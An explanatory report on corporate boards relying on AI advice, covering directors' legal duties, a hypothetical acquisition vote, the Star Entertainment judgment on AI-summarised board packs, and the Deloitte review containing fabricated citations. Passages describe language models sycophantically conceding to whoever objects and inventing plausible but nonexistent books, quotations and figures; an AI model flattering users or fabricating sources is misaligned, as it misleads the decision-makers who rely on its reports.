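# How boards of directors choose between AI and human advice

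## What a board decides, and what changes when the adviser is an AI system

A board of directors is the group with final authority over a company or other large organisation. It appoints and removes the chief executive, approves the strategy, the budget and the annual accounts, and decides matters too large to leave to managers, such as a merger. Some directors are also executives of the company. The rest, called non-executive directors, do not manage it and depend on others for most of what they know about it.

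That dependence is hard to escape. Non-executives typically meet a few times a year, often sit on several boards, and see little of daily operations, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*, which draws on conversations in 2024 with more than 50 board chairs, vice chairs and committee heads. Chairs arrange site visits to narrow the gap, but most of what a non-executive reads before a vote still comes from the managers whose work the board supervises. Outsiders provide a partial check. Auditors examine the accounts, lawyers advise on what the company may do and what it risks, and consultants and bankers value businesses and recommend courses of action, though managers often choose and brief the consultants. Managers and outsiders both supply what this report calls insights, meaning findings, forecasts, summaries or recommendations put to a board as grounds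 for a decision.

AI systems now supply insights too. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group announced that it had put a specialist AI tool into its boardroom, mainly to help executives prepare for meetings. The example comes from *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026), a lecture by the Chief Justice of New South Wales, which is among the fullest treatments of the subject by a sitting judge.

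In a hypothetical case, six non-executive directors of Calder, a haulage company, must vote on whether to buy Penrose, a cold-storage business, for £90 million. Calder's strategy team, which reports to a chief executive who wants the deal, has commissioned an AI analysis. A forecasting model fitted to past acquisitions gives a 70% chance that the purchase will earn back its cost within five years. A language model has used that forecast and 2,000 pages of Penrose's documents to write a twelve-page paper that recommends buying. The finance director opposes the purchase because she believes Penrose's largest customer, a supermarket chain, will leave when its contract ends next year. Her main evidence is a conversation with a former colleague who works at the chain.

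### What the law requires of the six

The duty of care is a director's legal duty to be informed and to act with reasonable care and diligence. It does not require directors to know everything. An Australian judge whom Bell quotes described the task as taking "a diligent and intelligent interest" in the available information, understanding it, and applying an enquiring mind.

Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, without a conflict of interest and on adequate information, even if it turned out badly. *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) explains that most jurisdictions have the rule or an equivalent, and cites a 1924 Delaware case for the underlying presumption that directors act with honest regard for the company's interests.

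The reliance defence protects a director who reasonably relied on information or advice from a competent person. Non-executives could not do their job without something like it, because nobody can personally recheck the accounts of a large company. The defence has limits, and the exact wording of the statutes matters a good deal when the advice comes from software.

### Governance with AI and governance of AI

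The legal scholar Andrew Godwin, whose terms Bell adopts, distinguishes governance *of* artificial intelligence from governance *with* it. Governance of AI is the board's oversight of the AI systems the company uses in its products and operations. This includes plans to replace staff with AI agents, and *Directors’ duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence* (Ahern, 2026) examines what boards owe employees in such cases. Governance with AI is the directors' own use of AI to prepare, deliberate and decide. *The Perennial Quest for Board Independence* (Kamalnath, 2020) similarly distinguishes decisions on investing in AI for the business from a board's use of AI to do its own job better.

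Surveys do not clearly separate boards' use of AI from their oversight of its risks. A 2025 survey of 638 American directors by the accounting firm PwC, which Bell cites, found that 35% said their boards had incorporated AI into their oversight roles. That could mean that directors question a model about their board papers, or that they have put AI risk on the agenda. Most of the chairs and committee heads who spoke to INSEAD Knowledge in 2024 had not brought AI into their board work, though some used it for personal tasks.

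The line is also harder to draw in practice. Calder's strategy team used AI in its ordinary work, which is the company's use, but the result then reached the board as advice. A non-executive who never uses a chatbot may still be basing decisions on AI output, perhaps without knowing it. Bell suggests that boards adopt policies under which managers disclose whether they used AI in a board paper, how they obtained the output and what they did to verify it. This disclosure would give the paper a provenance, which is a record of who or what produced the advice, from which data, and who checked it.

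### How a language model answers, and how a forecasting model does

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing. Given a passage, the program assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the program's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers then turn the model into an assistant through further training, in which people or other programs rate whole answers.

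When a director types a question, the model computes probabilities for the first token of a reply. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text, repeating until the answer ends. Commercial products also place the board papers in the text the model works from and let it search or run calculations. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These additions reduce errors, but the basic loop has no step that checks a sentence against the facts, so the model can produce a false figure in the same way it produces a true one.

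A statistical forecasting model does something narrower. Analysts pick an outcome, such as whether an acquisition earned back its price within five years, and fit a formula that predicts it from measured variables like the price, the debt and the target's size. The formula produces a number, often with a margin of error, and the analysts can test the formula on past cases that they held back from the fitting. In the Calder paper, a model of this sort produced the 70%, and the language model wrote the prose around it. A language model can also write "70%" without calculating anything, because documents of that type usually have a percentage at that point, so a director who sees a percentage in such a paper should ask which of the two models produced it.

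Both can be opaque systems, meaning systems whose users cannot see or reconstruct how they reached an output. A formula with six variables is easy to read, but a model built from thousands of decision trees is hard to follow, and a language model with billions of parameters is harder still, even apart from what its supplier keeps secret. A director can ask the language model why it recommended Penrose and get an explanation, meaning an account of why the system gave its output. But the model generates that account token by token, as it does all its text, and the account may not describe the process that produced the recommendation.

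### The two advisers compared

The board has watched the finance director make forecasts for years and knows something of her judgment, but probably less than it thinks. Few boards record how accurate forecasts were, and no finance director sees enough acquisitions to build a reliable track record. The forecasting model is easier to assess, since analysts can run it on hundreds of old deals and count its mistakes. The language model is harder to test. If someone asks it about a merger from 2015, the outcome may already be in its training text, in which case a good answer isn't evidence that it can forecast. Suppliers also replace their models often, so last year's results may belong to a different system.

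Questioning helps with both advisers, in different ways. The finance director can say what she does not know, and under pressure she will either give better grounds or visibly run out of them. A language model answers at any hour and never takes offence, so a non-executive who dislikes looking ignorant in front of colleagues may question it more freely. But Bell notes how calmly such systems change or withdraw a confident answer when a user objects, and he links this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking. Current models will argue at length, so the complaint in INSEAD Knowledge that AI "cannot argue for its recommendations" looks dated. However, they will argue for either side, so a director who pushes back and gets a concession has learned little about Penrose.

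A human adviser's reasons deserve more suspicion than they usually get. The finance director may have disliked the deal on sight and settled on the supermarket as her reason afterwards. She cannot inspect her own brain any more than the directors can inspect theirs, and the law has never required her to. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, writes that the judgment the law expects of directors themselves may be "carefully deliberated or driven by intuition". Opacity alone therefore does not distinguish the AI system from a human adviser. But the finance director does have grounds that others can check, such as a named customer, a contract with an end date, and a conversation she can recount and a colleague could follow up. The AI paper may also contain checkable grounds, if its citations to Penrose's documents hold up, and a director can test a few of them in an hour.

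An AI system has no personal stake in a deal, but the people who set it up may. Among human advisers, chief executives tend to earn more in bigger companies, bankers may collect most of their fee only if the deal closes, and the finance director would have to manage the debt and take the blame if it went wrong. AILA's *Revving up AI and directors’ duties*, from an Australian insurance law association, relays an argument by the law professors John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller that automated systems do not act out of self-interest, so owners should lose less to self-interested managers. The same passage adds that the discretion moves to whoever sets up and tests the system. At Calder, that was a team whose boss wanted the deal. One chair asked INSEAD Knowledge's researchers how AI could make a board more independent of management if it learned only from management's data, and the only good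 answer seems to be to get other data. Someone must also have chosen what the system would count as success, and "earns back its cost in five years" is only one of several definitions of the company's interest.

Human and AI advisers differ most in liability. Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026), a guide from an American law firm, points out that officers and outside experts have duties and professional reputations at stake in what they tell a board, and that directors can vet and question them, while an AI tool offers none of these assurances. The guide concludes that directors should test AI output and weigh it as one input among several, with no entitlement to deference. Consultants often cap their liability by contract, and companies seldom sue their own finance directors over a bad forecast, so the contrast can be overstated. Still, a person who may have to defend her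 advice later has a reason to be careful when giving it, and nothing comparable constrains an AI model.

The last weakness is fluency, which makes the others harder to see. AI output has a confidence and clarity of language that Bell calls "features which it has in common with the most accomplished of fraudsters". Human advisers also hide thin work behind good slides. But polished work takes people effort, and a muddled paper often reflects muddled analysis, so experienced directors have learned to judge the analysis partly by the writing. They can't judge a language model's work this way, because its prose is just as smooth when it has invented a contract clause as when it is right.

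Relying on an AI prediction differs from both using a traditional technical tool and talking with a human expert, according to NYU's *AI Judgment Rules* (2024), which summarises Langenbucher's essay. Directors may mistakenly treat an AI-generated paper as they would a spreadsheet or an expert's advice. This does not prove that human advice produces better decisions. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Will Make Boards More Effective* cites a series of corporate scandals in which dysfunctional human boards failed to identify or control a crisis.

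### The Calder vote

Deference means adopting a recommendation because of its source, without assessing its grounds. A non-executive defers by voting with the analysis on the assumption that a model fitted to hundreds of deals must be more reliable. Bell thinks it "extremely doubtful" that a director who merely adopts an AI recommendation could invoke the business judgment rule, since the rule protects a judgment and such a director has made none. Voting with the finance director because she is a person, or because she has usually been right, is also deference, although the reliance defence is more likely to protect a director who does so.

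Directors also take a risk if they ignore the analysis. Some scholars argue that the duty to be informed will grow into a duty to consult AI where it could add something. Patrick O'Malley, whom Bell quotes, expects courts to ask whether directors used every potentially useful tool. Bell finds the stronger versions of this view too prescriptive and thinks boards should ask whether they have enough reliable information to decide. His position seems more workable, because boards decide under time pressure and there is always another tool they could consult. But it would do little to protect a Calder director who has the analysis and doesn't read it.

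The board would do better to find out what the two advisers disagree about. Suppose that the purchase pays off 80% of the time if the supermarket stays and 20% of the time if it leaves. The model's 70% then implies a one-in-six chance that the supermarket leaves (0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7). If the finance director puts that chance at two in three, the same arithmetic gives 40%. The company and the figures are invented, but they show how the board can replace a choice between a machine and a person with a question about one customer, which it can investigate before it votes.

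Some board chairs have reported using AI in roughly this way. An Austrian chair told INSEAD Knowledge that he had asked a language model to simulate scenarios for a proposed acquisition, which helped his board see that the deal exceeded its appetite for risk. A Dutch chair had a model re-examine four of her board's conclusions; it confirmed three, and the board debated the fourth more deeply. These are the chairs' own accounts, and they don't show whether either board decided well.

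### What the board owes, and to whom

*Corporate Ethics in a Digital Age*, from the Institute of Business Ethics, describes the problems that AI raises for boards as "more values-based and philosophical than technical" and places them in the general debate about business judgment and appetite for risk. The legal scholar Vivienne Brand discussed the ethical side in a 2021 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Boards*. Bell cites her work on two of the hazards he lists: biases embedded in algorithms and users' ignorance of how a system reached its answer.

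The first of those hazards affects accuracy. Calder's directors owe the company a decision based on the best evidence they can reasonably get, and the 70% is good evidence only if Penrose resembles the deals it is based on. If few of the targets in those deals relied on a single customer for as much of their income as Penrose does, the model's past success is weak evidence about this purchase.

How much the directors must understand is more contested. Langenbucher (2025), in *Ownership and Trust*, rejects the view that boards may not use black-box AI, and proposes a matrix that assigns each use low, medium or enhanced scrutiny by the courts. Brand (2024), in *Directors' duties and AI regulation*, suggests that courts could cope, because the law of directors' duties developed around the company, which is also a complex artificial entity without a body, and judges have long experience of working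 out afterwards how an opaque organisation came to act as it did. The parallel is only partly helpful, because a court can question a company's managers and read their letters. It can recover a language model's prompts and outputs, but no witness can explain how the model got from one to the other.

Accountability gets harder to assign as more people and systems shape the advice. Pazdera (2026) observes in *Rethinking corporate responsibility in the age of Artificial Intelligence* that data, models, organisational incentives and human judgment together produce decisions in AI-assisted companies. If Penrose fails, the strategy team can blame the model, the supplier can blame the data, and the directors can blame the board paper. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap in such cases, meaning a harm for which no person seems fairly answerable. Company law instead presumes at the outset that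 the six directors who voted made the decision.

A board's decision also affects people who have no vote. If the AI paper counts on closing one of Penrose's two depots, with the loss of 300 jobs, the forecast treats those jobs as a saving, and the finance director very likely does too. *Trustworthy AI and Corporate Governance* (Hickman and Petrin, 2021) lists harm to third parties and discriminatory practices among the dangers of the spread of AI through companies. Data can also leave people out without anyone intending harm. INSEAD Knowledge describes a board that approved a health and safety plan based on surveys of the company's own employees, which left out contractors. Incidents fell in-house and rose at the contractors' sites. The fault lay in the surveys, and a human analyst could have missed it as easily as a model, but a director who asked whose answers were missing might have caught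 it. At Calder, the same question would lead to the depot and the 300 people whom the paper counts only as a cost.

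## The Star Entertainment judgment and directors who read board papers with AI

The paper for Calder's directors was twelve pages long, but directors of a listed company often have several hundred pages to read before a meeting, and many now put those pages through a language model. The Federal Court delivered the first Australian judgment to comment on this practice, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier*, on 5 March 2026. The judgment was mainly about what directors and executives of Star Entertainment Group, a casino company, should have done about the risk of money laundering there. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, had sued eleven of them for breach of the statutory duty of care.

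### What happened at Star

Much of the case concerned junkets. Justice Stewart, who dealt with two of the executives in 2025, described a junket as an arrangement between a casino and an operator to facilitate a period of gambling by a group of players. The operator stands between the casino and the gamblers, so the casino may not know whose money it is taking. Star's largest junket was Suncity, which had exclusive use of a gaming room called Salon 95. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) puts Star's turnover from Suncity at about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year and A$5.9 billion two years later. ASIC alleged that the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the general counsel, Paula Martin, kept dealing with Suncity after they knew of reports of criminal links.

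The rest of the case was about debit cards issued by China UnionPay, which did not allow customers to gamble with them. Star let its customers use the cards to withdraw gambling money from National Australia Bank cash machines on its premises. According to ASIC, customers withdrew more than A$900 million this way between 2013 and 2019. When the bank asked Star to confirm that nobody was using the cards to fund gambling, Star sent misleading answers.

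*ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026) recounts that Justice Michael Lee found Bekier had breached his duty in four of the seven instances ASIC alleged, and Martin had breached hers in all three. Bekier failed to deal properly with a report by the accounting firm KPMG on weaknesses in Star's anti-money-laundering controls, and did not take the card problem to the board. Martin failed to inform and advise the board about Suncity, and took part in misleading the bank. ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026) gives the penalties that followed in June. Bekier must pay A$700,000 and is banned from managing a company for six years, while Martin must pay A$400,000 and is banned for seven. Two other executives admitted breaches before the trial and received lighter penalties.

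ASIC lost against the seven non-executive directors and decided not to appeal. Australian law lets directors rely on what managers tell them unless they know, or with ordinary care should have known, facts that make the reliance unreasonable. In Hanrahan's account, ASIC could not show that a reasonable non-executive who knew what these directors knew at the time would have taken the steps listed in its claim. According to the court's official summary, reproduced in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)* (2026), it is irrelevant what an officer might have done with information he or she never had.

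The judge, Lee (2026), wrote in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* that clearing the non-executives "did not involve any endorsement of the quality of the Board's governance culture". He said the evidence had not generally shown vigilant directors applying an enquiring mind, and he attributed the dismissal to how ASIC had framed its case. The non-executives only narrowly avoided liability, in the view of LSJ (2026), the journal of the New South Wales Law Society.

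The result depended heavily on who had the information. Martin knew alarming things about Suncity and did not report them. AI that reads a board pack (the bundle of papers for a meeting) cannot find what an executive has left out of it, though it might catch what a tired director misses.

### Too much to read

The non-executives argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to absorb hundreds of pages before each meeting, particularly when critical papers arrived only minutes before it began. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes this argument and Lee's rejection of it. According to Shadow AI Watch (2026), an unsigned website that quotes the judgment at length, Lee also called the packs "Brobdingnagian electronic document dumps masquerading as board packs" that worked as insurance policies for whoever prepared them. But he held that a board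 controls the information it receives and must insist, through its chair, on papers that are both comprehensive and digestible.

He took that principle from *ASIC v Healey*, the 2011 ruling on the directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group. Relying on the finance staff and the auditors, they had approved annual accounts that listed roughly A$2 billion of debt as long-term when it fell due within a year. Justice John Middleton called for "a diligent and intelligent interest" from each director. He accepted that directors may leave the preparation of accounts to others and need not have "infinite knowledge or ability". But because they had to approve the accounts, they also had to read and understand them, and to ask further questions if anything in them called for it.

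At Centro, the mistake was in the document the directors approved, and they already had information showing it was wrong. Star's non-executive directors had not received much of what the company's executives knew. This partly explains why Centro's directors lost and Star's non-executives won, although both judges applied much the same standard.

The judgment also leaves a question open for directors who read board papers with AI. Star's non-executives were not faulted for missing information that never reached them. Unread information in a board pack must be treated differently, or the argument about the volume of papers would have succeeded. A director whose software left a page out of its summary would presumably be in no better position than one who had the full pack and did not read that page, but Lee did not have to decide that.

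A language model asked to summarise Centro's accounts would probably have repeated the false classification, because an accurate summary would include the accounts' errors. A director who remembered the loan dates could have caught it. A model might also have caught it if it had been given both the accounts and the year's board papers, and told to compare the debts in the accounts with the dates in the papers. Sharry and colleagues recommend similar uses, such as looking for anomalies in financial reports or finding out whether the board has considered a similar acquisition before.

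### What Lee said about AI

Lee's main discussion of AI takes up a few paragraphs of a judgment that has 1,959, by Shadow AI Watch's count. He thought it would be "jejune to deny" that many directors were using AI informally to prepare for meetings. It was much rarer for the whole board to have endorsed such use, partly because of worries about confidentiality and the law. He suggested that "principled and transparent use of emergent technology" could relieve some of the overload. He thought boards should discuss such use and adopt formal policies on it instead of quietly tolerating what he called "shadow" use.

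Near the end, in a passage that Shadow AI Watch reproduces, he said there was nothing inherently objectionable about getting help from AI, but warned against "a quiet normalisation of private reliance" on machine summaries that no agreed policy covered. He wanted openness from managers who use AI to write the packs and from directors who use it to digest them. Technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment", and the duty of care remains personal to each director.

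Lee's comments here are *obiter dicta*, remarks that were not needed for the result and do not bind later courts. ASIC did not accuse any director of misusing AI, and the disputed dealings took place years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Bekier and Martin would still have lost, and the non-executives would still have won, without these comments.

Lee's remarks on AI have carried weight, whether or not they bind other courts. Bell expressly endorsed Lee's view that boards should control AI use and make it transparent. Within a week of the judgment Joe Longo, then the chair of ASIC, told a conference of directors that every board needs to discuss its use of AI and settle its policies and appetite for risk. A director who later has to defend a decision in an Australian court should expect the other side to quote Lee. The reliance defence may be little help to a director who read only an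 AI summary, because the Australian statute protects reliance on advice from people.

Lee's formula depends on separating comprehension from judgment, but the boundary between them isn't obvious. Deciding which three of forty papers deserve an hour is a judgment, perhaps the most consequential one a non-executive makes before a meeting. A director who relies on an AI summary leaves that choice to the AI, so it is hard to see how the director could be using it only for comprehension.

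### What a summary leaves out

Suppose the managers of a casino today do tell their board about a problem like the one with the cards, but only in one sentence on page 312 of a 400-page pack. They write that the company's bank has asked, for the second time, what certain cash withdrawals were for. A director uploads the pack to an AI model and asks for the main points. The model returns a page on revenue, a hotel refurbishment and the vote on executive pay. Every statement on the page is correct, but it leaves out the bank's question because nothing in the pack marks that question as important. The question is in an appendix and is worded like routine correspondence.

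The AI might have picked out the sentence if the director had asked for every contact with a bank, a regulator or the police. But to ask for that, she would already have to know that such contacts matter in a casino. An experienced director therefore gets more from the tool than a new one, and the new director is less likely to realise this.

Often the director does not write the prompt. A board portal may have a button that produces a summary using an instruction the software supplier or the company secretary wrote. An instruction to "highlight strategic opportunities and decisions required" would unintentionally leave out most of what went wrong at Star. Management's executive summaries have the same weakness, and their authors may have something to hide, but directors know who wrote them and can allow for it. Few directors would think to ask for the text of a hidden instruction. A board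 that wants to know how a summary was produced needs that text and the name of the model.

A director can check what an AI summary includes by following a page reference and comparing it with the board pack, but nothing in the summary shows her what it left out. A late 2024 article from NACD, the American directors' association, concluded that the only way to know whether the AI had done a good job was to read the whole report, which defeats the purpose of using it. Models have since improved at handling long documents, but a better summary also gives its reader less reason to look at the original.

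NACD's conclusion is a little too strong. A director can read one paper in full, chosen at random, and see what the summary of it missed. She can also ask the tool for a line on every paper in the pack, so that none is left out unnoticed, and then ask narrow questions about the matters the board is responsible for. These checks help her estimate how often the tool misses things, but they don't identify what it missed this month. They are no substitute for reading a document that the board itself must approve, as at Centro.

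Official guidance goes further. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Using AI on board papers* tells directors not to let AI summaries replace their own review and questioning of the papers. *Using AI in the Boardroom*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, similarly treats a summary as no substitute for reviewing all the materials. Taken literally, this advice removes most of the time saving that made directors want the tool. It makes more sense if directors use AI after reading the papers, to find what they missed or work out what to ask.

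Lee's preferred remedy was a better board pack, and NACD's article agrees that summarising bad papers does not fix the underlying problem. But if papers are shortened, someone has to decide what to cut, and at most companies that person works for the chief executive. Star's executives were already keeping things from the board, and a demand for brevity might have given them another excuse to do so. Bell worries that managers might instead send longer papers once they know that directors have software to read them. If they do, the packs will become harder to read without AI, and directors will find it even harder to follow the advice to read everything.

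### How many directors do this

Estimates of how many directors use AI range from about half to more than nine in ten. The highest comes from OnBoard's *Most boards have no AI policy*, which OnBoard paid *Fortune* to publish. *Directors' Use of AI is Outpacing Governance* (2026), by the American law firm Thompson Coburn, cites a smaller survey. Bell and Shadow AI Watch relay the other estimates.

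| Survey | Who answered | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Directors, UK, March 2025 (in Bell) | Business leaders | 62.5% use AI in some capacity in their work | Covers all work, and about half of the users said only "sometimes" |
| PwC, US, 2025 (in Bell) | 638 directors | 35% said their boards had incorporated AI into their oversight roles | May count boards that merely supervise the company's AI |
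| Diligent Institute and *Corporate Board Member*, US, September 2025 (in Shadow AI Watch) | Directors of public companies | 50% use generative AI to prepare for meetings | Diligent sells AI tools to boards |
| Survey of US directors, 2026 (in Thompson Coburn) | 104 directors of public companies | 82% used generative AI for board work in the previous six months | Small sample |
| OnBoard, 2026 | 531 "governance professionals" | 92% of directors used AI for board work in the past six months | OnBoard sells board software, and its respondents may not all be directors |

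With 104 respondents, the 82% could be off by about seven points either way even if the sample were random, and directors who care about AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. The last two surveys also count a director who tried a chatbot once in six months as a user. OnBoard's figure a year earlier was 69%, so the rise may be more informative than the level if similar people answered both times. INSEAD Knowledge found much less use among the chairs it interviewed in 2024, but those interviews came before most of this growth, and chairs may differ from other directors.

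These figures don't show whether directors still read the papers, which was the question that mattered in Lee's court. A director who reads all 400 pages and then asks a model what she has missed counts the same as one who reads only the model's summary.

Policies have lagged behind. Only 22% of boards in the Diligent survey had adopted a formal policy on AI governance or ethics. Bell's researchers checked the published board charters of 21 of Australia's largest listed companies in April 2026 and found no mention of generative AI, though some of these companies may have private rules. OnBoard reports a 32-point gap in effectiveness between boards that govern directors' use of AI and boards that don't. But well-run boards probably write more policies of every kind, so the gap is poor evidence that the policy itself helps.

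### Lloyds' tool and the groupthink dispute

Lloyds Banking Group's tool, which Board Intelligence developed, is an approved alternative to a director's private chatbot. According to press reports that Bell cites, it helps executives prepare for meetings and may also review confidential material, help check decisions for bias, and assess the performance of executives and staff. Nicola Putland, the bank's corporate governance director, described the work as a trial that should give faster analysis and a broader range of perspectives.

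The hope that AI will broaden perspectives is the more ambitious of the two. Boards are prone to groupthink, in which members of a close group stop testing one another's views because agreement is more comfortable. A dominant chair may discourage dissent, or a new director may not want to seem difficult in her first year. These social pressures don't affect software. Pippa Begg, who runs Board Intelligence, has imagined directors with laptops reading out a prompt from the AI during a discussion: "Hang on, I think you're falling into this trap."

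Bell draws the opposite lesson from her example. He thinks the technology may stifle discussion or even direct it, because its confident tone encourages deference and directors may then unite behind its view. He quotes the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, who accepts that AI could break up a consensus around a dominant director but thinks that groupthink "may just as likely emerge around deferring to AI". Bell also cites an English judgment which held that directors breach their duty if they let a dominant colleague bamboozle or manipulate them into abandoning their own responsibility, and he observes that AI can bamboozle them too. He wants to protect argument about the task itself, which research on boards has found useful, as distinct from personal antagonism, which does harm.

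Neither side offers much evidence. Begg sells the product, and she described something directors could do without citing a meeting where they had done it. Bell writes that groupthink of this kind is "no doubt already underway", but his main support is Begg's remark and an older story about an investment firm.

A board can be more likely to miss something when all its directors rely on the same AI summary, even if the summary is more reliable than any one of them. If seven non-executives read the papers separately and each has an even chance of missing the sentence on page 312, the chance that all seven miss it is one in 128, or less than 1%. If they all read the same AI summary instead, and it has a 95% chance of including the sentence, the chance that the whole board misses it is 5%. That is about six times higher, although the summary is ten times less likely to miss the sentence than any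 one director. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that directors miss things independently. Directors who all skip the appendices don't, so the real difference would be smaller and might even be reversed.

Directors can keep some of that independence by reading different parts of the board pack in full, or by asking the model different questions. It probably also helps if each director states a view before anyone consults the AI, so that any objection it raises adds to what they already think. If they all read its assessment the night before, they may arrive with the same opinion and mistake their agreement for confirmation.

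### Confidential papers and AI-written minutes

A board pack contains unannounced results, takeover plans and legal advice. Lawyers warn that a director who pastes it into a public chatbot may expose all of this and lose legal privilege, which protects a client's communications with lawyers from disclosure to an opponent. Valeska Bloch, a partner at the law firm Allens, told AICD that unauthorised use of AI tools on board papers is the most common mistake she sees directors make with AI. Goodwin reports that recent American federal decisions support the warning about privilege for consumer-grade tools, and that data held by the supplier may remain available for litigation even if the user has set it to delete. Sharry and colleagues advise boards to treat AI chats like emails, which a court may order them to produce. A Delaware court has already used a chief executive's chatbot records as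 evidence against him.

AI tools that record meetings and draft minutes raise similar problems. Minutes should give the main points of discussion and the broad reasons for a decision, but need not record who said what. A transcript records everything, including half-formed objections that a director would soon have withdrawn. Skadden (2026), another American law firm, warns that AI-generated minutes can turn a candid discussion into a lasting record and deter directors from speaking openly. The recording may also be unintentional. Robins Kaplan's *Board Governance in the Age of AI* describes an online committee meeting attended by an absent member's AI assistant, which automatically joined every meeting in the member's calendar and sent notes to everyone on the invitation.

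Some suppliers offer to delete the transcript once the minutes are finished. Bell points out that the AI then can't draw on the board's past discussions, and that this ability is one of the better reasons for having such a tool. Deletion also has to stop when a lawsuit is expected, so Goodwin recommends a schedule that a legal hold (an instruction to preserve evidence) automatically overrides.

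## The Deloitte report and the rules on relying on experts

Directors can decide whether to put their own papers through a language model, but they have less control over how their advisers wrote them. In 2025 the Australian firm of Deloitte, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting groups, repaid about A$98,000 of an A$440,000 fee for a government report. The report cited books that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a judge. Deloitte's staff had used generative AI for the references and a summary of the court case without telling the client.

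### What the department bought

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations runs the Targeted Compliance Framework, a partly automated system that can cut the payments of people on income support who do not meet conditions such as looking for work. Between July 2023 and May 2024 the department found three faults in the system, which had affected at least 1,326 people. Two of the faults had gone unnoticed for more than five years. In December 2024 the department hired Deloitte to review independently whether the software did what the law and the policy required.

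Deloitte concluded that it could not give that assurance. The corrected version of its report, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), describes more than 370 rules built into the software, with no consistent link to the law or policy behind them. Where the law required a senior official or her delegate to exercise discretion, the reviewers found no record that a person had decided anything. The findings made news before anyone mentioned AI. When the report was released, Brookes wrote in *'Failure on top of failure'* that nobody could vouch for the validity of the system's automated decisions.

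### Who found the errors

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the report's references were fake. On 22 August 2025 a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* put the problem to Deloitte and to the department. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released show that the report repeatedly cited, with page numbers, a 2021 book on the welfare agency Centrelink that it attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Crawford confirmed that neither this book nor a second one credited to her existed. A journal article attributed to another scholar also seemed not to exist, and the report gave the wrong title for a real article by a third, Terry Carney.

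Seven weeks earlier, on 1 July, a department official had sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links in eleven footnotes. This was three days before the date on the final report. The broken links were only a weak warning, because most had just a stray space in the address and links break in honest work too. Apparently nobody had checked whether the cited books existed.

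Deloitte replied about seven hours after the department first raised the problem. It wrote that the errors affected only the footnotes and reference list and "in no way" the substance, and it apologised for any inconvenience, but it did not mention AI. The report had cited different pages of the nonexistent Centrelink book in six places, and Deloitte proposed to replace all six citations with one real book chapter that Crawford had co-written.

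Five days later the journalist pointed out an error in the main text. The report attributed two sentences to "Justice Davis" in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the leading case on "robodebt", a scheme in which the government used automated calculations to claim debts unlawfully from welfare recipients. The judge's name is Davies, and her orders have no paragraph 25 or 26, where the report placed the sentences.

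### What Deloitte disclosed, and when

The department had approved one use of AI, a tool based on ChatGPT that Deloitte proposed to help analyse the system's code. Deloitte provided a written account of the risks, and the department agreed to run the tool inside its own computing environment. Deloitte (2025) disclosed a second use in a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September. At the end of the review, the team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, for two "publishing related tasks". They asked the tools to shorten a prepared summary of the *Amato* case. They also entered the source list and draft citations, and asked the tools to complete the citations in the right style.

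Asking a language model to complete a citation is risky because, given an author's name and a subject, the model is likely to add a plausible title, publisher and page numbers whether or not the book exists. Supplying the source list should have reduced this risk, but evidently did not remove it.

Deloitte also told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, disputed this in a letter of 8 September, which the department has released (DEWR, 2025). She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised at once but had never told the department that generative AI was the cause. Deloitte withdrew its claim four days later, according to *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, an article in the human-resources trade publication HCAMag. The corrected report appeared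 on 3 October, a Friday before a long weekend. Its methodology section disclosed the approved use of AI on the code but not the unapproved use on the citations.

Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the total, because the payment had depended on a report of professional quality and Deloitte had acknowledged that its staff broke its policy on telling clients about AI. On 14 October Deloitte (2025) apologised again, in a letter from its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, who accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". By December the firm had repaid the money and the partner responsible was leaving, according to amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a blog's copy of an *Australian Financial Review* article. The Department of Finance was still investigating whether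 Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers, and had written to every federal agency that had hired the firm in the past year.

### Whether the recommendations stood

Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not change its findings or recommendations, and the department agreed. This is plausible for much of the report, because the reviewers had interviewed staff, studied internal documents and analysed the code. Citing a fake book about Centrelink does not affect whether 370 software rules lack documentation.

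The parts about law and system design relied more on published scholarship. Deloitte cited Carney's article to support a recommendation to rebuild the software in modules. The journalist objected that Carney was arguing against rigid conditions on welfare. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic", because modular software would leave room for human review of complicated cases. That answer is coherent, but it suggests that Carney's article was only loosely connected to the recommendation.

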